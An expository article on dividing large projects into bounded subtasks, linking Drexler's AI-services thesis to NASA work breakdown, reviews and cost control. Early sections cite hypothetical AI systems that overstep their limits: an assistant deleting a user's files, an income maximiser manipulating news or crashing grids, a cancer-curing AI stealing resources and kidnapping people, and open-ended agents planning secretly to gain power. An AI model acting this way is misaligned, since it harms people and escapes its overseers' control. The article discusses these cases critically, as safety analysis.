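# Bounded tasks: dividing large projects into nested subtasks with planning, review and correction

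## What a bounded task is

A bounded task is an assignment with limits on its scope, time, resources, authority and permitted effects, and with an end that people can recognise. Large engineering projects consist mostly of such assignments. Thousands of people design an airliner, each doing a smaller job with a budget and a due date, and some of these jobs are to make other people's work fit together.

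Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that AI systems can carry out very large projects by dividing them into bounded subtasks, so that no single system needs an open-ended assignment. This matters to AI safety because many of the field's worst scenarios begin with a very capable system pursuing a goal that has no natural stopping point.

### Five limits

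Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that the objectives of ordinary system development come with bounds on purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side-effects. He adds time when he describes AI services as delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds authority. Combining these gives five limits:

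- **Scope** is the work that the assignment covers and, by omission, the work that it leaves to others.
- **Time** is a deadline or a maximum duration.
- **Resources** are the money, computation, materials and labour that the worker may use up.
- **Authority** covers the decisions that the worker may take, and the accounts and tools that the worker may use, without asking anyone.
- **Permitted effects** are the changes to the world that the worker may cause on the way to the result.

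The permitted effects are the easiest part to forget to state, because they seem too obvious to mention. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who tells an AI assistant to "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files. The request had a scope, the work would take seconds and cost almost nothing, and the assistant evidently had access to the files, but the user never said to keep them.

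An everyday assignment can have all five limits. Drexler's example is travel planning, in which the bounded task is to make the reservations. At the other extreme, he describes a system that has read and write access to the internet and aims to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The table compares the two, with invented details for the trip.

| Limit | Booking a trip | Maximising income |
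|---|---|---|
| Scope | One return flight and three hotel nights | Anything that brings money into the accounts |
| Time | Finish by noon on Friday | None given |
| Resources | $1,200 | Whatever the system can obtain |
| Authority | May charge one card; must ask before buying a non-refundable fare | Read and write access to the internet, including other AI services |
| Permitted effects | New bookings only; existing ones stay as they are | No restriction |

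The booking ends once the traveller has the tickets, but the income assignment has no end point because another dollar always counts as an improvement. The assignment also doesn't restrict how the system makes money. Drexler points out that a system that had bet on a price falling could profit by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking to him around 1990 that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The goal is unbounded because "best possible" sets no limit on effort. "Choose a move within three minutes, on this computer" is also a chess task, but it limits the time and hardware.

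A bounded task limits the work, but it doesn't limit how much the worker knows or how intelligent it is. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system takes in one string of text and puts out another, and then the job is done. Yet it would translate better if it knew more about history, chemistry and human motives.

### Three ways to impose a limit

Suppose the traveller wants the agent to spend no more than $1,200. The traveller can write that figure into the instructions, which is a stated limit, or give the agent a card that the bank declines above $1,200, which is an enforced limit. A third, much harder option is to build an agent whose goals give it no reason to spend more than $1,200, which is a built-in limit.

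Most of the *Model Spec* consists of stated limits. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Instructions from OpenAI's system messages, developers and users come next, followed by guidelines that can give way to context. A stated limit works only as well as the model understands and follows it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Instructions also leave gaps. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its side effects. Even a carefully worded assignment therefore leaves some of the task's limits to the model's judgement.

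The *Model Spec* also describes an enforced limit. Through the application around the model, a developer can set the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model may produce, and the model cannot change it. The same message format includes a signal that the assistant has finished and is handing back control. The model generates this signal itself, so this stopping point depends on the model's judgement.

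Drexler emphasizes enforced limits. He notes that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks, and that the same is true of a group of systems, since no component can pass on information it does not have. This holds even when nobody understands how the components work. But an enforced limit covers only what somebody thought to cap. Deleting a folder takes very few tokens, so a token cap would not have helped the user with the untidy desktop.

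Built-in limits concern what a system is trying to achieve. Drexler expects ordinary development pressure to produce them to a considerable degree. If developers train a system on objectives bounded in space, time and scope, and penalise it for resource use and for effects outside the task, it gets no reward for distant consequences and loses reward for off-task activity. More optimisation should then make the system keep more closely to the task. An entry on limiting AI systems on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, sets a stricter standard. It uses the word "taskishness" for an AI that only wants or tries to do a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation. The text of an assignment doesn't show whether a system has this property. A spending cap that holds isn't evidence of it either, because the cap would hold whatever the system's goals were.

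Much of the disagreement over bounded tasks arises because writers have different kinds of limit in mind. *The open agency model* (Drexler, 2023) contrasts single agents, whose open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power, with organisations of AI systems, where bounded tasks "include time and budget constraints". One reader replied that people can put time and budget constraints on a single agent too. The reader is right about stated and enforced limits. Drexler's contrast holds only if working on small tasks affects what a system aims at, or if limits are easier to enforce on many small assignments than on one large one. He argues for both claims, which need separate evidence.

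### Leaf tasks, coordinating tasks and the example tree

Decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks whose results together complete it. Subtasks that are still too large are divided again, so the whole project forms a tree of tasks.

In a project to design a small weather satellite, designing the battery bracket is a leaf task near the bottom of the tree, because one engineer or one AI system can do it directly. Above it is a coordinating task that covers the whole battery assembly. Whoever holds this task assigns the bracket, the wiring, the heater and the other parts, decides what has to pass between them, and combines the results. The bracket and the battery share an interface, meaning the things two parts must agree on to work together. Their interface consists of the position of the bolt holes, the weight the bracket must carry and the heat that flows through it. The person designing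 the bracket can ignore almost everything else about the battery.

An agent, in the sense used for current products, is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete an assignment, usually with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The word has no precise boundary. In a 2018 talk that shares its title with the 2019 report, Drexler was inclined to apply it to any system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world, including self-driving cars. He said many useful services would be agents, but agents "pursuing bounded tasks with bounded goals". An orchestrator is an agent that holds a coordinating task, though a human manager can hold one too.

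The tree shows assignments but doesn't specify who or what carries them out. Drexler warns readers of the 2023 essay that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". One large model could fill every position in the satellite project, in separate runs with separate instructions. The bracket task would still be small, but the system doing it might be able to design the entire satellite, or do many things unrelated to satellites.

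A project with 1,000 leaf tasks in groups of ten keeps the later arithmetic simple. Each group needs one coordinating task, which makes 100. Those 100 also form groups of ten, with 10 coordinating tasks above them, and a single task at the top coordinates the 10. The total is 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 coordinating tasks, and 1,111 tasks altogether. A regular tree with N leaf tasks in groups of b needs (N − 1)/(b − 1) coordinating tasks, here 999/9 = 111. Smaller groups need more coordinating tasks, about 250 for the same 1,000 leaf tasks in groups of five.

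Real projects are far less regular, with deep branches next to shallow ones. But the example still shows that the top task, which covers the whole project, deals directly with only ten subtasks, the same number as every other coordinating task in the tree. It doesn't show whether the holder of the top task can work from ten summaries without knowing most of what lies beneath them.

### Drexler's thesis and its roots

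Drexler argues that AI systems with bounded tasks can together provide the practical benefits that people have hoped to get from a single system with an open-ended goal. In 2019 he called the result comprehensive AI services, a growing set of services that includes some that develop new services and some that coordinate others. He held that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in scope and duration. His 2023 essay gave the name "open agency" to a way of organising work that separates proposing plans from criticising them, carrying them out and monitoring the results. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he compares this with the human institutions that send spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understands everything involved, and concludes that neither grand nor narrow undertakings require "free-running agents pursuing open-ended objectives".

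Drexler uses cancer research to show what would change under his thesis. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had imagined a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer, and listed some of the behaviour that this goal doesn't rule out: stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, and kidnapping human test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody has to give an AI system such a task. Biomedical research already consists of very different jobs, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating funds and reviewing proposals. AI systems could take these over piece by piece while regulators and physicians kept their roles. Drexler cautions that adherence to the services model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors", and he expects trouble from people who put capable services to bad uses.

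Most of these ideas are old, and Drexler says in his preface that he made little effort to trace their origins. He mentions Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in making pins, and his model of a planning task is engineering design, which applies finite materials, time and money to bounded ends. A reader of *The open agency model* saw a similarity to the work of Max Weber and Herbert Simon, organisation theorists who had studied how to get human officials to perform defined roles. Since the 1970s, AI planning researchers have written programs that break a goal into subgoals until each one matches an action the program can take. In AI safety, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, distinguished a general AI that carries out short-term goals for its users from one that engages in self-directed, open-ended operations. Paul Christiano's amplification,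 from the same period, divides hard questions into easier ones for many copies of an assistant to answer.

Drexler's thesis depends on the answers to three questions. The first is whether people and AI systems can divide hard work at all. An engineer can design a satellite's battery bracket separately from the rest of the satellite. A mathematical proof or a military strategy may be harder to divide, and if much of the most valuable work is like that, there will be constant pressure to give all of it to one system.

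An agent given a small task may still have large aims, or may come to treat a modest goal as Minsky's imaginary chess player does. Stating and enforcing limits can partly restrain such an agent, but doesn't show that its aims are small.

The reader who asked about time and budget constraints also doubted that the whole stays limited when every part is. The reader pointed to misaligned corporations made up of good people and to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder makes a reasonable choice and together they ruin the pasture.

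## How engineering projects are divided into work packages

The Fermi Gamma-ray Space Telescope is a real example to compare with the invented weather satellite, because many of its planning documents are still public. Fermi, which NASA called GLAST until after the launch in 2008, observes gamma rays, the most energetic form of light. Charged particles from space far outnumber gamma rays and can be mistaken for them. The main instrument therefore has an outer shell, the anticoincidence detector, which registers charged particles so that the telescope can discard those events.

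The detector was a small part of the mission, with a budget of $10.74 million over seven years. In *AntiCoincidence Detector (ACD) Critical Design Review (CDR)*, its manager, Thompson (2003), presented the design, schedule and costs to a review board just before the team began building the flight hardware.

### The work breakdown structure

Engineers call the task tree a work breakdown structure. The US Department of Defense issued its first standard for them, MIL-STD-881, in 1968, and the standard is mandatory for its acquisition programmes, according to *Examples of Work Breakdown Structures*, a reference page from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). NASA also requires a work breakdown structure. In its Systems Engineering Handbook, NASA tells technical teams to take time early to break down the product and work out the schedule and resources.

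NASA's *WBS Handbook*, revised in June 2025, defines a work breakdown structure (WBS) as a "product-oriented family tree". Each entry should be something that somebody delivers, such as a circuit board or a set of test results. "Design", "manufacturing" and "pipe fitters" make poor entries because they name an activity or a kind of worker. People can check whether a circuit board exists and works, but engineering in general has no definite end.

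In the Fermi project, David Thompson was responsible for element 4.1.6, the anticoincidence detector. Ken Segal led element 4.1.6.3, the detector's shell of plastic tiles that give off light when a charged particle hits them. Within that, Alexander Moiseev led 4.1.6.3.2, the 89 tiles and the fibres that carry their light to sensors. The GLAST LAT Project's *Anti-Coincidence Detector Subsystem Schedule (Preliminary)* divides the work further, into jobs as short as a few weeks. For a prototype connector between the fibres and a light sensor, it allows two months for design, five weeks for fabrication and two weeks for testing how much light got through, how repeatable the connection was and how temperature changes affected it.

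At some point on each branch, managers give one organisation responsibility for an element's technical content, schedule and cost. NASA calls this a control account. Its manager divides the near-term work into work packages, each covering a specific job such as a test, a drawing set or a piece of hardware. Work too far off to define in detail goes into larger planning packages. Branches can stop at different depths, and NASA recommends dividing further where the risk, cost or complexity is higher.

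The subtasks must cover all of the parent's work. In *WBS Concepts*, GAO says that a parent's children must add up to the parent. If there is a gap, nobody does some necessary job, and if there is an overlap, two groups do the same job or each leaves it to the other. To check for these problems, NASA recommends listing the requirements along one side of a grid and the elements along the other, then marking each place where an element serves a requirement. An empty row or column shows either a requirement that no one is working on or work that nobody asked for.

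A companion document, the dictionary, describes what each element includes and how it connects to other elements. These connections need as much care as the elements themselves. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two teams used different units.

Thompson's team divided the work on the detector into ten elements. Only three produced its main flight hardware: the tile shell, the electronics base and the protective outer blanket. The other seven covered management and systems engineering, safety, a test and calibration unit, ground equipment, and three separate integration and testing jobs. Integration therefore had its own lead and place in the budget. Jim La, for example, led the integration of the detector's hardware and the later support for fitting it to the telescope.

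In January 2002, reviewers found that the detector was "not ready to be baselined" because its cost estimate had no verifiable breakdown behind it. This meant that NASA couldn't yet commit to the detector's cost and schedule. The team rebuilt the breakdown from the bottom up, with more than 800 scheduled activities, and passed a second review in July.

### Requirements passed down

The people responsible for each part of the tree also need to know how good its product must be. NASA's *Gamma-ray Large Area Space Telescope (GLAST) Science Requirements Document* (1999) begins with the mission's scientific objectives, including studying gamma-ray bursts and dark matter. Engineers then turned such objectives into numerical requirements for the telescope, and used those to set numerical requirements for its subsystems.

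One of these numbers was a rejection factor of 100,000 to 1 for charged particles. Ormes, Meetre and colleagues (1999) treated it as a requirement on the whole system, since every subsystem helps to tell charged particles from gamma rays. The part of the telescope that measures energy could recognise protons but not electrons, which leave the same pattern as a gamma ray. Moiseev, Norris and colleagues, in *Anticoincidence Detector for GLAST*, therefore assigned the anticoincidence detector a rejection factor of at least 3,000. The rest of the telescope had to supply the remaining factor of about 33 (100,000 ÷ 3,000).

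*LAT ACD Subsystem Specification* (Ormes, 2001) required the detector shell to have an average detection efficiency of 0.9997, which means missing about one particle in 3,000. It also limited the detector to 205 kg and 31 watts and required it to last five years. Nearly every requirement came with a way to check it, by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection.

The efficiency figure then influenced the design of the parts. The tiles expand and contract with temperature, and simple joints would have needed gaps of at least 2 mm between them. Shiblie (2001) explains in *LAT Anticoincidence Detector Subsystem Preliminary Design Report* that gaps of that size would let too many particles through. The team decided to overlap the tiles in one direction and cover the remaining gaps with ribbons of light-emitting fibre. Washington University in St. Louis was assigned to make the ribbons, a task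 that required no knowledge of dark matter.

When two requirements conflict, they are hard to assign to separate people. A very energetic gamma ray can send secondary particles back out of the telescope and set off a tile, causing the telescope to reject a good event. This effect cut the efficiency of Fermi's predecessor, EGRET, by more than half at high energies. Setting the tiles to respond only to larger signals reduces the problem but misses more of the charged particles that the tiles are meant to detect. Thompson's team settled on a threshold of about 0.3 of the energy that a typical charged particle deposits. Someone responsible for only one of the requirements would have had no reason to choose this compromise.

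### Schedules, critical paths and reserves

A project schedule lists how long each task takes and which other tasks must finish first. A task can start only when the slowest of those predecessors is done. If *S* is a task's earliest start, *d* its duration and *F* its earliest finish, then

*F* = *S* + *d*, where *S* is the largest *F* among the tasks it waits for.

Planners use this rule to work forward to a completion date. They then work backward from the deadline to find the latest date each task can start without delaying the project. The difference between the latest and earliest start is the task's slack, or float. The critical path is the chain of tasks with the least slack.

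The detector's tile shell was due in December 2003, but the team didn't plan to mount it on the electronics base until 3 March 2004, so that branch had about two months of slack. The custom chip for reading the light sensors had no slack of its own. The team planned to send the final chip design to the factory in February 2003 and to have tested chips by October. Circuit boards, assembly, three months of environmental tests and shipment to the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California would follow. If everything went to plan, the detector would be ready on 25 August 2004, two months before the telescope needed it.

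Thompson acknowledged that testing had already exposed problems with the second version of the chip, and that another round of manufacture and testing would take at least four months. One unplanned round would therefore have taken at least twice the two-month reserve.

Delays also become more likely where several branches meet. Suppose a coordinating task in the example tree can begin only when all ten of its subtasks are finished, and each has an independent 90% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real delays often have common causes, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a manager who combines ten reasonable schedules with no reserve will usually be late.

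NASA keeps reserves of money and time at more than one level. A project manager controls one set, and headquarters may hold another, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026). The telescope project held all the contingency for the detector's cost, mass and power, and the detector's team had to submit a request to use any. A project can use central reserves wherever problems arise, and subsystem teams can't spend them without its knowledge.

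Some risks lie outside the tree. Thompson warned that projects had sometimes lost staff and test facilities to crises in other NASA programmes. In 2025 NASA's civil service workforce shrank by nearly 22%, and GAO found that 25 of the 36 major projects had since reported effects from the reduced staffing.

### Cost control by earned value

A project that has spent the 500 it planned to spend by June may still be in trouble if it has finished less work than planned. Earned value shows this shortfall by counting finished work at its budgeted cost.

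If each of the 1,000 leaf tasks in the example tree has a budget of 1, the total budget is 1,000, excluding the cost of coordination. The plan calls for 500 finished tasks by June, but by then workers have finished 400 and spent 500.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost index | completed work ÷ actual spending = 400 ÷ 500 | 0.8 |
| Schedule index | completed work ÷ planned work = 400 ÷ 500 | 0.8 |
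| Forecast total cost | total budget ÷ cost index = 1,000 ÷ 0.8 | 1,250 |

Each unit of money has bought only 0.8 units of planned work, and the forecast assumes that this will continue. If the overrun so far was bad luck and the remaining 600 units of work cost what the plan allowed, the total would be 500 + 600 = 1,100. To finish within the original 1,000, the project would have to complete those 600 units with the remaining 500 units of money, which requires an index of 1.2, compared with 0.8 so far.

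The calculations work at any level of the tree, provided that the budgets are consistent. The *Project Control System Manual* of Jefferson Lab, a US physics laboratory, requires the budgets of the work packages and planning packages in a control account to add up to the account's budget. A manager near the top can therefore notice a bad index, trace it to one branch and ask the people there what went wrong.

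But the indices are only as accurate as the record of finished work. If workers estimate their own progress, a task can be reported as 90% complete for months. A stricter rule gives no credit for a task until its product has passed its check, and this rule is easier to apply to small packages. The schedule index also treats all late work alike, so 100 unfinished tasks with plenty of slack give the same 0.8 as 100 on the critical path. And it returns to 1 when the project ends, however late, because all the planned work is then complete.

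### Review gates

Reports of progress don't settle whether the design will work. NASA projects therefore pass through a series of review gates, where people outside the team examine the evidence before the project commits more money. NASA's procedural requirements for systems engineering, NPR 7123.1, set entry and success criteria for each one. The main criteria for three design reviews come to roughly this:

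| Review | What the team must bring | What the reviewers must find |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements | Proposed requirements and a concept of how the system will operate | The requirements meet the mission's objectives, and the team can allocate and verify them |
| Preliminary design | Agreed requirements, a preliminary design, draft interfaces, and cost and schedule estimates | The design should meet the requirements at acceptable risk, with adequate margins |
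| Critical design | A detailed design, interface documents and plans for manufacture and testing | The design is mature enough to build and test, with adequate margins |

Teams must also deal with the problems that earlier reviews raised. Fermi's detector received 62 requests for action at a peer review in July 2001, 12 at its preliminary design review six months later and 3 at the follow-up in July 2002. Some requests required experiments. Reviewers asked whether repeated heating and cooling would damage the tiles, so the team cycled a tile and its fibres more than 340 times between −65°C and +45°C and measured a performance loss of less than 5%.

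Ten people sat on the board for the critical design review in January 2003. They included specialists in mechanical, electrical and thermal engineering, as well as the chief engineer and the systems engineer of the telescope that would receive the detector. The last two had a strong interest in finding problems before the handoff.

Even a good review left some questions open. The team had no full-size engineering model, so it tested components and subassemblies and used analysis to predict how the complete detector would behave. The first full-scale test would be on the unit intended for space. Later accidents in which every part worked have shown that component tests can't reveal every problem.

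At each key decision point, a senior official, advised by review boards, decides whether a major NASA project can enter the next phase. NASA's Associate Administrator, the agency's most senior civil servant, makes the decision for projects costing more than $2 billion, and the head of the relevant mission directorate makes it for smaller ones. The most important decision comes after the preliminary design review, when NASA sets the cost and schedule it will measure the project against.

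NASA must also report to two congressional committees if development costs are likely to exceed that baseline by 15%, or if a milestone is likely to slip by six months. If the overrun is above 30%, the project can't keep spending beyond a set period unless Congress reauthorises it.

Projects often stop for reasons other than a failed design review. GAO found that NASA had paused or otherwise stopped seven major projects during GAO's latest assessment and cancelled an eighth. Four of the seven were parts of the Artemis Moon programme, for which NASA cited schedule problems and a change in its mission plans.

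### Changing an agreed design

Once a group has agreed on a design, a change to one part can disrupt work others have already done, so engineers handle changes through a process called change control. Someone describes the proposed change, the people affected work out its consequences, and a configuration control board or manager with authority over all the affected parts accepts or rejects it. The team then updates the documents so that everyone works from the same version.

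The authority to change a work breakdown structure depends on the level being changed. Under a contract clause that NASA offers as typical, the contractor may rearrange the lower levels as long as it notifies the agency, but it can't change the top levels without a change to the contract.

A design may have to change even when the designers have done their job, as happened with the protective blanket around Fermi's detector. The blanket had to have at least a 95% chance of surviving five years without a puncture from small meteoroids or space debris. Its estimated chance was 96.6% under the debris model NASA had been using, but only 86.1% under a newer one. The team took a sample to a test facility in Houston, fired aluminium particles about 2 mm wide at it at 7 km per second, and concluded that the blanket needed a stronger shield. NASA approved a redesign costing about $25,000, but the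 team waited for the final requirements before starting because the extra material would also have to fit limits on thickness and mass.

Mass was a continuing problem. In December 2001 the team was working to a limit of 205 kg, which was an estimate of 199.3 kg plus a small share of the recommended reserve. Shiblie recorded that going over the limit required a board's approval. By January 2003 the telescope project had approved increases to 235 kg and then 280 kg. The expected mass was 270 kg, more than the original estimate plus the entire recommended reserve (260.2 kg).

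The mass limit did restrict the detector team's authority, because someone who oversaw the whole telescope had to decide whether the spacecraft could carry another kilogram. But as a prediction of how much mass the task would need, the limit was too low by almost a third. Anyone who relies on bounded tasks to contain a human or artificial worker can expect frequent requests to move the bounds, and the outcome will depend heavily on who answers them.

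### How well the system works

GAO has listed NASA's management of major projects as a high-risk government activity for more than three decades. Its latest assessment, from July 2026, is fairly encouraging about the past year. Of 18 projects in development, two reported further delays, totaling two months, and three reported cost overruns, totaling $501.4 million. A probe for studying the edge of the Sun's influence launched three months before its committed date with $22.2 million of its development reserves unspent.

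The same 18 projects had cumulatively overrun their baselines by about $4.7 billion and 14 years. The Orion capsule accounted for almost three quarters of the excess cost. It ended development about $3.5 billion over its $6.8 billion baseline, far beyond the 30% threshold, but still carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026.

Overruns at NASA are concentrated in a few projects. According to GAO's *NASA* (2025), most of the 53 major projects that had completed development since 2009 avoided significant overruns, while three accounted for almost half of the total. Yearly totals can therefore mislead. The cumulative overrun fell from $7.6 billion to $4.4 billion between 2023 and 2024, but GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) attributes this mainly to two expensive projects leaving the list. The total will fall again in 2027, when Orion leaves the list.

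Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected a much broader record, covering more than 16,000 projects of many kinds around the world. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, reports that about 48% kept to their budgets, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% kept to both and delivered the promised benefits. Cost overruns averaged 1% for solar power, 60% for aerospace and 120% for nuclear power. Flyvbjerg blames much of this on optimism and on promoters who knowingly give low estimates to win approval. Critics, including the construction researcher Peter Love, object that the size of an overrun depends on which early estimate it is measured from, and that some of the later spending paid for additions to the project.

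These figures show that division, reviews and careful accounting often fail to keep a project within its original cost and time, though the products usually get built. They don't show that dividing the work causes overruns, because almost every project of this size is divided and there is no undivided group for comparison. A work breakdown structure also can't correct an estimate that somebody made low on purpose.

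It is also hard to know how much management methods contribute to a project's success. The US Navy's Polaris programme, which put nuclear missiles on submarines in 1960, became famous for a scheduling method called PERT. Planners made three estimates of how long each task would take, an optimistic one (*a*), a most likely one (*m*) and a pessimistic one (*b*), and calculated an expected duration of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. They used these durations to find the critical path through the network of tasks. *Background of the WBS Concept* traces an early form of the work breakdown structure to a diagram in the 1959 paper by Malcolm, Roseboom, Clark and Fazar that introduced PERT.

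In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky concluded that PERT had contributed little to building the missile and was valuable mainly for its reputation. Officials in Washington believed that the Navy's project office had a uniquely modern way of managing, so they were less inclined to interfere. Sapolsky's finding concerns the scheduling method, not the division of the work. Separate contractors developed the missile, its guidance, the launcher and the submarine's navigation, and the project office had to make these parts fit together.

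## Where to divide a project, and how finely

A work breakdown structure shows how managers have divided a project, but not whether they divided it in good places. Designing the weather satellite's battery bracket is a sensible leaf task because the designer needs only a few facts about the battery. Splitting the left and right halves of the bracket between two designers would make each job smaller, but they would have to consult each other about almost everything.

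### Strong links inside, weak links between

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) called systems that divide well nearly decomposable. In such a system, the parts of each subsystem interact strongly, while the interactions between subsystems are "weak, but not negligible".

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building will be at about the same temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run is affected only by the average temperatures of the other rooms, so one thermometer per room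 is enough.

Someone coordinating subtasks can work from summaries when the parts affect each other only through a few totals. If a satellite's battery affects the other subsystems only through totals such as its mass, power and heat, the coordinator needs only those figures. But a summary will probably leave out the exact position of one battery cell, even if that position matters to the antenna.

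Simon pointed out that very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, although he thought such systems were common in nature and in human organisations. In the economy, one of his own examples, most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so no division leaves consumption weakly linked to the rest.

### The two watchmakers

Simon illustrated the advantage of stable parts with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each of Hora's watches therefore takes 111 assemblies, arranged like the coordinating tasks in the example tree.

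Suppose the phone has a 1 in 100 chance of ringing during each placement, so a placement succeeds with probability *q* = 0.99. Finishing an assembly of *n* parts takes *n* successes in a row. Let *E*ₙ be the average number of placements this takes, including the failed ones. A watchmaker who has placed *n* − 1 parts tries one more, and with probability 1 − *q* has to start again:

*E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*ₙ

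Solving this from *E*₀ = 0 gives

*E*ₙ = (*q*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *q*).

Tempus, for whom *n* is 1,000, needs about 2.3 million placements on average. Hora needs about 10.6 for each assembly of ten, or 1,174 for all 111, so Hora is about 2,000 times faster.

Simon's own estimate was about 4,000. He reasoned that Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete, but that Tempus loses 20 times as much work at each interruption and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. This counts only five placements for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average loss when the phone rings, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and take all ten placements. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimate.

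The size of the advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of interruption per placement | Tempus's placements | Hora's placements | Hora's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 times faster |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times faster |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 10% slower |

If nothing ever goes wrong, Hora's method is slightly worse, because joining the subassemblies adds 110 placements. Joining is also very easy in the story, since Hora can attach a finished subassembly as quickly as a single screw and it always fits.

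### Hiding decisions that are likely to change

A watch's design stays fixed during assembly, but engineers keep changing a design while they work on it. The computer scientist David Parnas wanted to divide software so that each change would affect as few people as possible. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he compared two ways of dividing a small program. The program takes lines of text, rotates each line to put each word first in turn, and prints all the rotated lines in alphabetical order.

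Most programmers would have divided the program by the steps of the work: read the lines, rotate them, alphabetise them and print them. Parnas instead gave each module a design decision to hide from the others. For example, only the line-storage module would depend on how the text was held in memory. Any other module that needed the third letter of a word would get it by calling that module.

He then listed decisions that programmers might later want to change, and worked out which modules each change would affect.

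| Decision that might change | Modules affected if divided by step | Modules affected if divided by decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| How to pack letters into memory | All | Line storage |
| Storing an index of the rotations instead of the rotated lines | Rotation, alphabetising, output | Rotation |
| Alphabetising everything at once | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

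Parnas used "module" to mean an assignment of responsibility, so his rule applies to the division of labour as well as to code. Under the first division, the programmers must jointly design the tables in memory that all their modules use. Under the second, they need to agree on little more than the names, inputs and outputs of some functions, so they can start working separately much sooner.

A straightforward version of the program would run more slowly under the second division, because the modules call on one another constantly. Designers can also easily reveal too much about a module. Parnas admitted that he had specified the order in which his rotation module listed its lines, which needlessly ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

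His evidence was limited to a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, some student projects and a language translator. The rule also relies on someone guessing correctly which decisions will change, and some changes have effects that no boundary can hide. For example, a stronger blanket for Fermi's detector would have added mass, which affects the whole telescope.

### Mapping who needs what

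Before dividing a project, engineers can list which tasks need information from which others. They can put this list into a square table called a design structure matrix, which Donald Steward developed. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) explains how to use the matrix to order and group tasks.

Suppose the team working on the satellite's battery has five tasks and first lists them in alphabetical order. An X means the task on the left needs information from the task at the top.

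| | Bracket | Cells | Heater | Power budget | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bracket** | – | X | X | | |
| **Cells** | | – | | X | |
| **Heater** | X | X | – | | |
| **Power budget** | | | | – | |
| **Wiring** | | X | X | | – |

An X above the diagonal means that a task needs something from a later task. Its designer has to guess, and may have to redo the work when the answer arrives. This order has three such marks. Moving the power budget and the cells to the front leaves one:

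| | Power budget | Cells | Bracket | Heater | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power budget** | – | | | | |
| **Cells** | X | – | | | |
| **Bracket** | | X | – | X | |
| **Heater** | | X | X | – | |
| **Wiring** | | X | | X | – |

No ordering of the tasks can remove the last dependency, because the heater's designer needs to know how much heat escapes through the bracket, and the bracket's designer needs to know where the heater will go. The team should give both tasks to one person, or expect the two designers to exchange drafts several times. The other three tasks can go to separate people, who work in sequence.

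Eppinger and colleagues work through an example in which twelve tasks reduce to one group of four, one group of three and five separate tasks. They also describe a matrix that NASA researchers made for a spacecraft antenna, with more than 50 tasks and a few tightly linked groups of 5 to 20. Groups that large suggest that parts of a real project may be hard to divide further.

In complex projects almost every task depends slightly on many others, so a table that only marks which tasks depend on which makes everything look connected. Eppinger and colleagues replace the marks with numbers for the strength of each dependence, so that planners can concentrate on the strong ones, much as Simon's approach would suggest. But planners can enter only the dependences they know about, and Eppinger and colleagues observe that engineers rarely know all of them in advance.

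### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of mismatched units at an interface that engineers had identified and specified correctly. The spacecraft often fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled which way it pointed. Ground software from the contractor Lockheed Martin calculated how hard each firing had pushed the spacecraft, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the results to work out its path. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface document required newton-seconds, but the software supplied pound-seconds, so the navigators underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

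The navigators were aiming for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. Engineers later estimated that the orbiter had come within 57 km, below the 80 km minimum they thought it could survive. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, put the cost of the spacecraft at $125 million.

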